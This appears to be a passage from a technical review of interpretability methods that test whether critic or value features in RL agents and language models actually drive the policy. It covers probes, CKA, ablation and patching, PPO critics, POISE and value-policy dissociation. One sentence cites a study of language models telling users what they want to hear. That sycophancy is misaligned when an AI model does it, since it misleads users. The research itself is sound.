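In 2023, Yuan and colleagues retrained DAAC and IDAAC from the released code, with 10 runs per game. Their DAAC scores were close to the original ones on most games, such as 17.0 on new BigFish levels compared with 17.8. They found that the adversary didn't improve DAAC significantly. IDAAC scored higher than DAAC on Plunder (23.5 vs. 20.6) and Miner (9.6 vs. 8.5), but slightly lower on Ninja, Jumper, StarPilot and Heist. Their settings list a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999, which makes differences in level length affect the value much more. The adversary still made little difference, perhaps because without the value loss, little in training pushed the actor's trunk to encode timing.

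In 2025, Garcin and colleagues trained separate PPO networks with and without an advantage head, using the same numbers of passes as DAAC and the same weight of 0.25 for the head. The head made no noticeable difference to scores. The two sets of experiments are compatible if a value head trained on small batches lowers scores and an advantage head has no effect on them. DVAC would then fall behind DAAC because of its value head, and most of DAAC's lead over PPO would come from separating the networks and giving the critic more passes. This is an inference across two different programs, since nobody has reported all three versions side by side.

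They also measured how much of the information available in its frames the actor extracted:

| Agent | Value information | Level information |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate networks | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| PPO with advantage head | 96.9% | 53.2% |
| PPO with MICo on the critic | 93.9% | 60.4% |
| PPO with both | 100.0% | 57.0% |
| PPG | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| PPG with advantage head | 98.4% | 63.3% |

In PPO, adding the advantage head did not change the share of level information. The actor also kept at least as much value information as before, so learning to predict advantages doesn't remove value features from a trunk. A researcher could use a probe to read the value from a DAAC actor, even though that network has never had a value head. In PPG, the advantage head lowered the share of level information by 12 percentage points, but this had no noticeable effect on scores either. Much of the level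 information in PPG's actor may therefore be harmless, as its good scores on new levels already suggested.

The advantage head did matter in one combination, with the MICo loss on PPO's critic. The MICo loss alone made the agent play worse, but adding the advantage head sharply improved performance. The combination also reduced the value information in the frames the agent collected. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the head cancelled a bias that MICo had introduced into data collection through the critic. If they are right, an advantage head can change an agent's behaviour by changing which states it visits during training, even where it adds nothing the policy needs to choose well in those states.

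## How can one test whether a feature read in the critic drives the policy?

An advantage head is closer to the agent's choices than a value head, but a reading from either leaves open whether the policy uses the features behind it. Suppose a researcher has found a coin feature in the critic. Five kinds of test could help, and they support different conclusions:

| Test | What a positive result supports |
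|---|---|
| Probe the actor for the critic's feature | The actor encodes it |
| Compare the actor's and critic's features as a whole | The two networks treat the same frames as similar |
| Measure how far the value direction overlaps with the policy's directions | Some of what changes the value could also change the policy |
| Remove or swap the feature and record both outputs | The actor uses it |
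| Watch the agent where correlated features come apart | The agent pursues what the feature stands for |

### Probing the actor, with controls

A researcher can look for the coin feature in the actor by running both networks on the same frames and training a linear probe to predict the feature's strength in the critic from the actor's activations. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in that strength that the probe predicts on new frames. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores about 0.

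A high R² can mislead, because an image contains a lot of information before any trained network processes it. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have no critic and no reward. The probes had to predict a number that is 0 throughout a failed attempt and 0.99ᵏ when a successful attempt has k steps left. They got these R² scores:

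| Source of the features | New attempts at familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (general vision model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The policies scored near 0.75, but a random projection, which involves no learning, reached 0.56, and a vision model not trained to control robots reached 0.69. Only the remaining 0.07 or so suggests something particular to the policies, such as having learned to estimate their chances of success. Even that may partly reflect selection, because Zhang and colleagues report the best layer of each network, and there were several to choose from in the robot policies. Pi0, a policy from the same family as Pi0.5, scored only 0.30. A trained policy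 can therefore do worse than a random projection, either because it has lost the information or because a linear probe can't read it.

The matching control for an actor and a critic is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the actor. If the probe scored 0.75 on the trained actor and 0.70 on the untrained copy, training the actor would have added very little to the score.

A probe might also rely on the task and the time step, because some tasks are easier than others and successful attempts get closer to the end with every step. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared 4,605 pairs of frames from the same task and time step whose labels differed by at least 0.2. The Pi0.5 probe ranked 94% of the pairs correctly. When they randomly swapped which frame counted as better, accuracy fell to 50%, but this control shows little because any probe would score about 50% on swapped pairs. Ranking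 the same pairs with DINOv2's features would be a harder test. For a Procgen agent, comparing frames from the same level would prevent the probe from succeeding just by recognising levels.

A forecast of success should also depend on the robot's task. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instruction but kept the image, the probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. The probe may have learned what progress generally looks like, so that its score depends little on the goal.

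The researchers also used the probe to choose actions. Pi0.5 proposed 16 action sequences at a time, and a simulator played out the first five actions of each. A selection rule then combined the probe's score with the success and reward recorded in the simulator. With this rule, the robot succeeded in 44.3% of attempts at a plate-pushing task, compared with 33.7% when it picked a proposal at random. This doesn't show that Pi0.5 uses value information when it acts on its own, because the researchers had connected the probe to the choice of action. The comparison also can't separate the probe's contribution from the simulator's.

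*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for policy features. Probes trained on features from Pi0.5 predicted how much of a successful attempt was left with an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for features from PaliGemma, the vision-language model that Pi0.5 is built on. The paper attributes the difference to training on robot actions. But this Pi0.5 had also trained on 5,000 attempts in the same simulated environment, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the images. Fine-tuning another vision-language model on attempts from that environment, without training it to act, raised its score from 0.63 to 0.76.

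### Two probing studies of separate networks

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, looked for estimates of state value inside PPO agents that play two-player Pong. They concentrated on an agent with separate actor and critic networks, and adapted contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. Each moment of the game gives two observations, one from each player's side. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the two values should sum to zero. The probe is trained to produce outputs that sum to zero, and an extra term in the training loss stops it from outputting zero every time.

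The probe found value-like directions in the critic's late layers with some versions of the extra term. In the critic's early layers and in the policy network, it tended to find features that track which side the ball was on or approaching. Like value, these features reverse when the players swap sides, so they meet the probe's requirement equally well. Only supervised probes, trained to predict the value head's output, recovered value from the policy network.

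Dumas and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and did not compute a quantitative score for either kind of probe. The critic's output was also not very informative, because it stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent. A supervised probe could therefore predict much of that output from the ball's position alone. The result suggests that the policy network contains enough information to predict the critic's output, but not that it has a separate value feature. Dumas and colleagues had also trained agents with a shared trunk but didn't inspect them.

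*TDHook* uses linear probes to predict an agent's action from each layer of its policy and value networks, and from the raw observation. The agent was trained with PPO to balance an inverted double pendulum, and its two networks are separate, each with six hidden layers of 32 units. The policy network's layers gave better predictions than the value network's. The value network's earlier layers still gave better predictions than the raw observation, but the probes on its last layers overfitted and could no longer recover the action.

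This agrees with Garcin and colleagues' finding that separate critics encode less about actions. It also shows that the result can depend on the layer, so a researcher who probed only the critic's last layer would miss action information that earlier layers contain. But the raw observation is a weak baseline, because even an untrained network transforms its input nonlinearly, which can make the action easier for a linear probe to predict.

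### Comparing whole representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks without first choosing a feature. Let X be a table of the actor's features, with one row per frame, and Y the same table for the critic. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the calculation. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ record how similar each network makes every pair of frames. After centring them to get K̄ and L̄,

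CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

where ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) uses it to compare two policies layer by layer on the same states, and the same procedure would work for an actor and a critic.

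However, a high CKA doesn't mean that the actor has a particular critic feature. Suppose four frames cover every combination of clear or blocked ground and a near or distant coin. The actor encodes only the ground, while the critic encodes both the ground and the coin:

| Critic's features | CKA with the actor |
|---|---|
| Ground and coin equally large | 0.71 |
| Ground three times as large | 0.99 |
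| Coin three times as large | 0.11 |

The actor has no coin feature in any of these cases. CKA changes because it depends on the relative sizes of the features. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that CKA is unchanged by rotations and uniform scaling, but not by arbitrary linear transformations. CKA can also underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, according to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023), so comparing a convolutional layer in one network with a fully connected layer in the other can be misleading.

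A related method tests which frames a network represents similarly. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained a shared-trunk PPO agent to reach a goal through six forks in a maze, as well as a DQN agent, which learns the value of each action, with the same architecture up to the output layer. They measured the cosine similarity between features for every pair of positions. PPO's features were similar for positions with the same best action, while DQN's were similar for positions that play equivalent roles in the maze, which in this task also have the same value.

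Halvagal and colleagues checked that the two groupings overlapped little enough to compare. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action were also equivalent in the maze. They also trained an algorithm that learns values from its own current experience, as PPO does, and it behaved like DQN. This makes the learning objective a more likely cause than the way the agents collected data.

They conclude that the policy's gradient dominated PPO's trunk. This may not be true of every PPO agent, because the balance depends on the value coefficient and the scale of the rewards. PPO's critic also estimated values less accurately than DQN did. But the similarities are averages over all the features, so a trunk organised mainly by action can still hold a small coin feature that the value head multiplies by a large weight.

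### Measuring overlap in the weights

In a shared-trunk agent with single-layer heads, let w be the value head's weight vector. The overlap is the share of w's squared length that lies in the policy's directions. With 256 features and 15 actions, the overlap expected by chance is 5.5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. An overlap of 15% would be well above chance, but most of w would still lie in directions that have no effect on the policy.

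The same weights can be used to test a single feature. If the coin feature moves the last layer along v, the value changes by w·v and each logit changes by the corresponding entry of Wv. If these entries are all equal, the differences between logits stay the same, and so do the current action probabilities. This calculation doesn't work for separate networks, because their heads take different feature vectors as input.

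### Recording the value and the policy after one edit

The best way to find out whether the policy uses a feature is to change it and record both outputs. In the toy network, where h₁ signals clear ground and h₂ a nearby coin, setting one feature to zero at a time on a frame where both equal 1 gives:

| Edit | Value | Change in value | Probability of running | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
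| None | 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Remove h₂ | 1 | −3 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Remove h₁ | 3 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.33 nats |

The last KL divergence is

0.881 × ln(0.881 / 0.5) + 0.119 × ln(0.119 / 0.5) ≈ 0.33

Removing h₁ makes the agent equally likely to run or jump, while removing h₂ leaves the policy unchanged, even though h₂ looks three times as important as h₁ when judged by the value alone. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and would be 0.43 nats with the edited policy first.

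Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, compared which parts of a frame affected the actor and the critic in A3C agents, where the two shared every layer except the last. They blurred one small region of a frame at a time and recorded half the squared change in the actor's logits and in the critic's value. The regions that mattered most to the actor were generally very different from those that mattered most to the critic. In Breakout, the trained actor responded to the ball and paddle, while the critic responded to the part of the wall where the agent could tunnel through.

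Like the chess maps, this is evidence about the image, not internal features. The squared change in the logits can also be large when every logit shifts by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. The KL divergence avoids this problem, but Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) measures how much a policy relies on a key by computing the KL divergence between its action probabilities with and without the key, at six locations and at several points in training. Measuring at several locations is important because a policy may use a feature only in some states. For example, the coin could have no effect on a straight path but determine which way the agent turns at a fork.

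The KL divergence can also overstate a change in behaviour when probability moves between Procgen actions that have the same effect. Summing the probabilities of equivalent actions before calculating the divergence would solve this.

### What to put in place of the feature

The result of an edit depends on what replaces the feature. Suppose h₁ averages 0.8 during play. Replacing it with this average lowers the value by only 0.2 and gives a KL divergence of 0.009 nats, even though the policy depends entirely on h₁. Setting h₁ to zero has a much larger effect, but in a real network it may also produce activations that never occur in play.

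*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the same difficulty with attention heads, which are parts of a language model, not policy or value heads. In a pilot test, replacing the outputs of either of two groups of heads with averages lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50, so the test didn't distinguish the groups. The main experiments set the outputs to zero, and the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

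Patching is often a better choice for game agents. The researcher makes two versions of a frame, one with the coin and one without, and copies the feature's activation from one to the other, so the inserted value is one the network produces itself. Copying both ways is worthwhile, since some edits to the maze agents worked only one way. Removing random activation directions of the same size would show how much the policy changes from damage alone.

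A small effect can also mislead, because a network may have several copies of a feature. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of why language models tell users what they want to hear, removing ten attention heads together had 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum of their separate effects for two of the three behaviours studied. If an actor has two coin features and either one is enough, removing one may give a KL divergence near zero even though the policy uses the coin. Removing the coin from the image, as the CoinRun team did with buzzsaws, gives a useful comparison.

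### Where to make the edit

The right place for the edit depends on the architecture:

| Design | Where to edit | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk, including single-network PPG and DCPG | The shared trunk | KL divergence and value, from one edit |
| Only early layers shared | The shared layers if the feature is already there, otherwise the actor's own layers | KL divergence, and the value if the edit is in a shared layer |
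| Separate PPO networks | The actor, once the feature has a known location there | KL divergence |
| Two-network PPG and DNA | The policy network's trunk | KL divergence and the policy network's own value output |
| DAAC and IDAAC | The policy network's trunk | KL divergence and the advantages, minus their policy-weighted average |

An edit to a shared trunk reaches both heads, as in the CoinRun weight edits. If the networks are separate, removing a feature from the critic after training can't change the agent's actions. The KL divergence between the policy before and after the edit would be zero even if the actor had an identical feature and depended on it. This edit shows only how the feature affects the value.

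The researcher therefore has to locate the feature again in the actor. A probe can show that the information is there, but its weights may not give the right direction to edit. Suppose one unit in the actor equals s + n and another equals n, where s is 1 when a coin is near and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated variation. The probe recovers s by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Removing that direction leaves both units equal to s/2 + n, so the coin still affects them. The difference between average activations with and without a coin nearby is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and removing this direction eliminates the coin's effect. In experiments on images, *TDHook* likewise found concept directions more effectively with differences of averages than with probe weights.

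A researcher who can't find the feature in the actor can still change the observation and compare how the two networks respond. The researcher gives both networks the frame with and without the coin, then records the change in the critic's value estimate and the KL divergence between the actor's two action distributions. Large changes in both would show that the actor and critic respond to the coin, though possibly through different features.

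### Behaviour where correlated features come apart

Even if removing the coin feature changes the policy, the agent may use the coin only as a landmark. To find out what the agent pursues, a researcher has to separate the coin from whatever usually accompanies it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy-distinguishing" for situations where the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour. If these situations are rare in training, a policy that pursues the stand-in can still score near the maximum, so a high training score doesn't show which goal the policy pursues.

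Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apart from occasional trials in which it got stuck and excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line. A critic feature that responded to the yellow line in training could have represented either its colour or its shape, and the training mazes alone couldn't have shown which one guided the agent.

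Tests like this need a baseline too, because an agent may run into an object by accident. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a randomly placed coin that it couldn't see. Their trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The coin seems to have influenced their behavior somewhat.

The same baseline could help test the critic's coin feature. A researcher would put coins in random places and run the agent with and without the corresponding feature in the actor. If the agent collects coins more often than the baseline, and removing the feature brings the rate down to the baseline without making the agent worse at avoiding obstacles, the feature helps direct the agent to coins. If the rate doesn't change but the critic's value estimate falls, the feature probably matters mainly to the critic,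 unless the actor has another way of detecting coins.

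## Do language models give the same answers?

When PPO is used to train a language model, that model is the actor. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. It comes from either a reward model, which is a network that predicts which responses people prefer, or a program that checks whether the answer is right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, the value of an unfinished response is the probability that the finished response will be right.

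### One transformer or two

These models are transformers, which compute a hidden state, a list of numbers, for every token at every layer. A shared design adds a value head, usually one linear layer, to the policy's last hidden state. A separate design uses a second transformer as the critic, with a value head in place of the layer that scores possible next tokens.

Sources differ on whether the actor and critic usually share a network when training language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, says that attaching a value head to the policy is common. Most of the training software uses a separate critic instead. NVIDIA's *PPO*, a guide to the NeMo RL library, describes a separate value model trained alongside the policy, and NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* adds that this model has the policy's architecture but its own squared-error loss. By contrast,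 an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* had the user supply one transformer with a value head. Separate critics therefore seem to be the norm in current large-scale training, though this is based on a few libraries and not a survey.

The main drawback of a separate critic is the extra computation. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the critic runs a full forward pass on every sampled response and a backward pass for its own update. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation. Sharing a network is attractive when memory is limited. *CLaaS* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model through a small set of added weights, and its critic shares the model's backbone and the actor's learning rate.

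A separate critic can have its own training schedule. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a learning rate 15 times as high for the critic as for the actor. In runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising this ratio from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to +0.11. As with R², always predicting the average would score 0, so the first critic was far less accurate than that. *T1* also trains the critic for one pass over a set of tasks before the policy takes its first step. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives another reason for separation: early value updates could damage the pretrained policy.

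Many language models have no critic to read. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline instead of a critic's estimate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a learned critic need less data than those without one, so critics may become more common again.

The counting argument for Procgen agents doesn't carry over exactly to a shared transformer. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers in each hidden state and scores about 150,000 possible tokens, so almost any change to the last hidden state changes some token's probability. But when only three next tokens are plausible, two differences between logits nearly determine the next token's probabilities, and most directions in the hidden state only affect tokens that the model would almost never write. The directions that matter change from one token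 to the next. As with LSTM agents, a test of whether the policy uses a direction also has to cover later actions, which here are the remaining tokens of the response.

### Networks that start out the same

The separate actor and critic of a Procgen agent normally start from different random weights, but in language models they often start from the same trained network. In ModelScope's *Configuration Guide*, the critic's starting model defaults to the policy's, and the example in verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* starts both from the same checkpoint, or saved weights. The critic can also start from the reward model, as it did in the 2020 summarisation work.

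If the actor and critic start from the same checkpoint, their hidden states are identical before training. Every feature in the critic is then also in the actor, in the same direction and at the same layer, even though the two networks share no gradients. Much of this similarity may survive training. Finding a critic feature in the actor is therefore evidence that the actor encodes it, but not that reinforcement learning created it or gave it a role in the policy. The natural control is to look for the feature in the starting checkpoint.

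The two networks may change by different amounts during training. The optimisers usually used for language models change each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so with the rates in *T1*, the critic's weights could move about 15 times as far per update as the actor's. A direction found in the critic may therefore need adjusting before it works in the actor. None of these sources measures how similar the two networks remain.

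### Critics that miss the wrong step

With γ = λ = 1, a common setting for language models, the critic gets the same training target for every token in a response: 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The critic has to learn from many responses which steps raised or lowered the chance of success.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in *TPPO* whether the critic's value follows the chance of success. They stopped responses at fixed fractions of their length, sampled continuations from each point to estimate the chance of success, and checked whether the critic's value and this estimate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic's value rose by 0.036. Across all responses, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the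 time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than guessing.

Many of these changes may be too small to estimate reliably. In a second test with a fixed actor, Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than the estimated noise, and a standard critic still scored only 51.2%. Their critic, which adds up one output per token and converts the sum to a probability, scored 53.9%. Policies trained with it scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

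A critic could fail this test and still distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, which may be enough for a useful baseline. But a rise or fall in its curve wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had detected progress or an error.

### POISE reads the value from the actor

Choi and colleagues replaced the critic with a linear probe on the actor. Their method, POISE, predicts the average reward the policy would get on a prompt. For Qwen3-4B, the probe receives three kinds of input:

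1. The average hidden state at layer 19 over the last ten tokens of the prompt.
2. The same average over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning.
3. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities over the whole response, the reasoning and the answer.

The policy samples two responses to each prompt. The probe learns to predict the reward of one response from the features of the other, so it can't succeed by detecting whether the response that supplied the features is right. Each response's baseline is also the probe's prediction from the other response's features. Suppose the probe predicts 0.7 from the first response's features and 0.4 from the second's. If the first response is right (reward 1) and the second is wrong (reward 0), their advantages are 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and 0 − 0.7 = −0.7.

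Crossing keeps each baseline independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from, so the baseline doesn't bias the policy gradient. When Choi and colleagues instead computed each baseline from the response's own features, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

They compared the probe with a separate critic on four models and five datasets, training both on 4,096 examples. The critic started from the policy's checkpoint, and in most cases all its weights were trainable. The probe had a smaller average error in 16 of the 20 comparisons and a higher correlation with the measured value in 18. Some of the correlations were:

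| Policy | Task | Critic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coding | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Coding | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Following instructions | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.50 | 0.66 |

However, the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received information from one attempt at answering it. This probably explains much of the difference. Choi and colleagues tested the inputs separately on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B:

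| Input to the probe | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 |
| Hidden states from the prompt | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.78 |
| Hidden states from the reasoning | 0.82 |
| All except length | 0.83 |

Given only the prompt, the probe had a lower correlation than the critic in the first table (0.68), although the two tests weren't identical. Entropy alone did better than that critic, and entropy is a property of the actor's output rather than an internal feature of the network. The full probe also reached 0.81 with hidden states from layer 1, where the model has done little processing, so the deeper layers added only a little to what entropy and the latest tokens provided.

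The critic's training set was also small for a network of its size. A correlation of 0.06 on coding suggests that it had hardly learned the task, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a well-trained critic could do.

A fairer test used PPO with a critic that reads the response as the model writes it and trains throughout the run. PPO averaged 49.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, and POISE averaged 50.1. On a broader set of tasks, PPO scored 57.2 and POISE 58.1 with Qwen3-4B, and they scored 49.3 and 49.9 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. POISE matched PPO's training results with much less compute, but these scores don't measure how accurately either method predicts value.

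Of the four claims, POISE provides good evidence for the one that the actor encodes value, or at least signs of it in its own attempts. As with a value head behind a stop-gradient, the probe's loss can't change the features it uses. But the policy doesn't use the probe's output as it writes, and Choi and colleagues didn't edit the features that the probe uses. A model might therefore use information about difficulty to decide how long to reason, or it might not use it at all.

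### Right in the probe, wrong in the policy

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined values directly relevant to the next action. They prompted the language models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B to act as agents, without training them on the tasks.

In the first task, the agent had 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid. It could observe only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed every free cell and obstacle found so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 12.6% of maps, and the other two models on 55 to 58%. All three often went back and forth between the same actions. The second task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits an instruction. The reward ranges from 0 to 1, depending on how well the purchase fits.

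Luo and colleagues defined value differently in the two tasks. On the grid, the value of a move was the negative of the shortest distance to the goal after that move, with unexplored cells counted as free. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 continuations sampled from the same model. There the probe compared two products using the hidden states at their names in the list of allowed clicks.

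The probe was right while the policy chose wrongly in 34% to 58% of grid states and 40% to 44% of the WebShop comparisons. The opposite happened in less than 2% of grid states and 8% to 13% of the comparisons. Luo and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation.

The WebShop figures depend on which choices entered the test. Luo and colleagues kept only states in which repeated sampling from the model had produced clicks on at least two different products, so the model was already undecided. Its preferred click was the better one in about half of the comparisons. The value estimates are also noisy. If a purchase earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of 40 continuations has a standard error of 0.08, so products with similar values can be ranked in the wrong order. The probe's accuracy of about 80% shows that the labels were far from random, but some of the policy's apparent errors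 were probably near-ties.

### Why the probe's direction steered badly

Luo and colleagues then tried to steer the policy toward the action the probe favoured by adding a direction to the hidden states. They measured how the log-probability of that action changed relative to the alternative. The smallest edit that should change the probe's reading by a chosen amount had little effect on the policy at any layer. Larger edits along the probe's direction steered the policy at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

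Their alternative, natural value transport, starts from differences that occur when the input changes. On the grid, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They recorded the change in the hidden state, Δh, and the change in the values that the probe read, Δv. In WebShop, Δh and Δv were the differences between two products. With a single value difference per pair, as in WebShop, the direction that best predicts Δh from Δv is

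B = Σ wΔvΔh / (Σ wΔv² + λ)

where w is the weight of each pair and λ is a small constant that keeps B from growing too large. This is essentially an average of the observed changes, with more weight on pairs whose values differ more.

The earlier example of a coin signal s, with one unit equal to s + n and another equal to n, shows why the directions can differ. The probe's weights are 1 and −1, so the smallest edit that raises its reading by 1 adds 0.5 to the first unit and subtracts 0.5 from the second. When s itself rises by 1, the probe's reading also rises by 1, but the first unit rises by 1 and the second stays the same. If the policy responds to the sum of the two units, the edit has no effect on it, while the change in s does.

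In the models, the natural direction shifted preferences most consistently in the later layers. Neither random directions nor scrambled versions of the natural direction did so consistently, even though they were just as large. Luo and colleagues then let the probe pick the better action at each step and used the natural direction to push the policy towards it:

| Task | Model | Score without steering | Score with steering | Decisions changed |
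|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24.2% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 16.9% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37.3% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The grid scores are success rates on 100 maps, so the gains of 6 and 9 points could be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 16-point gain, but that gain is still small given that the agent's probe ranks the moves correctly in about 98% of states. Always following the probe should solve far more than 30% of the maps, so the edits evidently failed to correct many of the wrong moves.

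### Who computes the value?

The probing results could mean that the model evaluates its actions and then doesn't use the result, as the name "value-policy dissociation" implies. They also fit a simpler explanation, in which the model encodes the facts and the probe computes the evaluation from them.

Suppose the hidden state has one feature that equals 1 when the goal is above the agent and another that equals 1 when the cell above is blocked. A probe trained on the researchers' labels could score the upward move as the first feature minus twice the second. When both features equal 1, the score is −1, so a sideways move with a score of 0 ranks higher, even though the model itself may never have combined the two facts. Luo and colleagues found that the hidden states do contain such facts, since other linear probes recovered the status of 96% to 98% of the cells.

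Where a known obstacle forces a detour, the value probe did much better than a rule that moves straight towards the goal and ignores obstacles. This rules out a probe that reads only distance to the goal, but one that combines distance with nearby obstacles would beat the rule too. The probe also improved in the middle layers, but this need not mean that the model computes values there. The probe reads the last token, and a transformer needs several layers to bring information about the map from earlier tokens to that position. Some improvement would therefore appear even if the model only gathered this information and did not compute values from it.

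A stricter control would train the same probe to predict a quantity that also depends on the map but that the model does not need to compute, such as the distance to an arbitrary corner. If the probe predicted this equally well, its success with the goal would be weak evidence that the model evaluates moves.

The steering results alone can't establish that the policy responds to value. Blocking a cell changes the values of the moves, but it also changes what the model encodes about the cell. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the prompt may alter more than value information. The natural direction could therefore work by making the model behave as if a wall were there or, in WebShop, by making a product look like a closer match to the instruction. In either case, the policy would be responding to something that normally accompanies value, rather than to value itself.

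### From prompted models to trained agents

A prompted model has no critic, and Luo and colleagues' models were not trained with reinforcement learning on the grid or shop tasks. PPO training on these tasks would push the policy toward using any feature that predicts advantages, so the gap between what a probe can read and what the policy does might be much smaller in a trained agent.

The grid values also differ from a critic's, which would reflect the policy's loops and mistakes. The smaller Qwen model fails on most maps, so an accurate critic would often give a low value to a cell two steps from the goal, even though Luo and colleagues' label for that cell is close to the maximum. The WebShop values are closer to what a critic learns because they come from the model's own continuations, but they compare actions, as an advantage head does.

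The study shows that even accurate information about which action is better can be decoded from a network that doesn't act on it. A critic's reading of the state alone is a less direct guide to action, so it gives even less reason to assume the policy uses the features behind it. We don't yet know how large the gap is between what can be decoded and what the policy uses in actor-critic agents. Researchers could measure it by comparing the probe with the policy on the same grid states before and after PPO training, and by testing the separate critic's features in the actor at both points.
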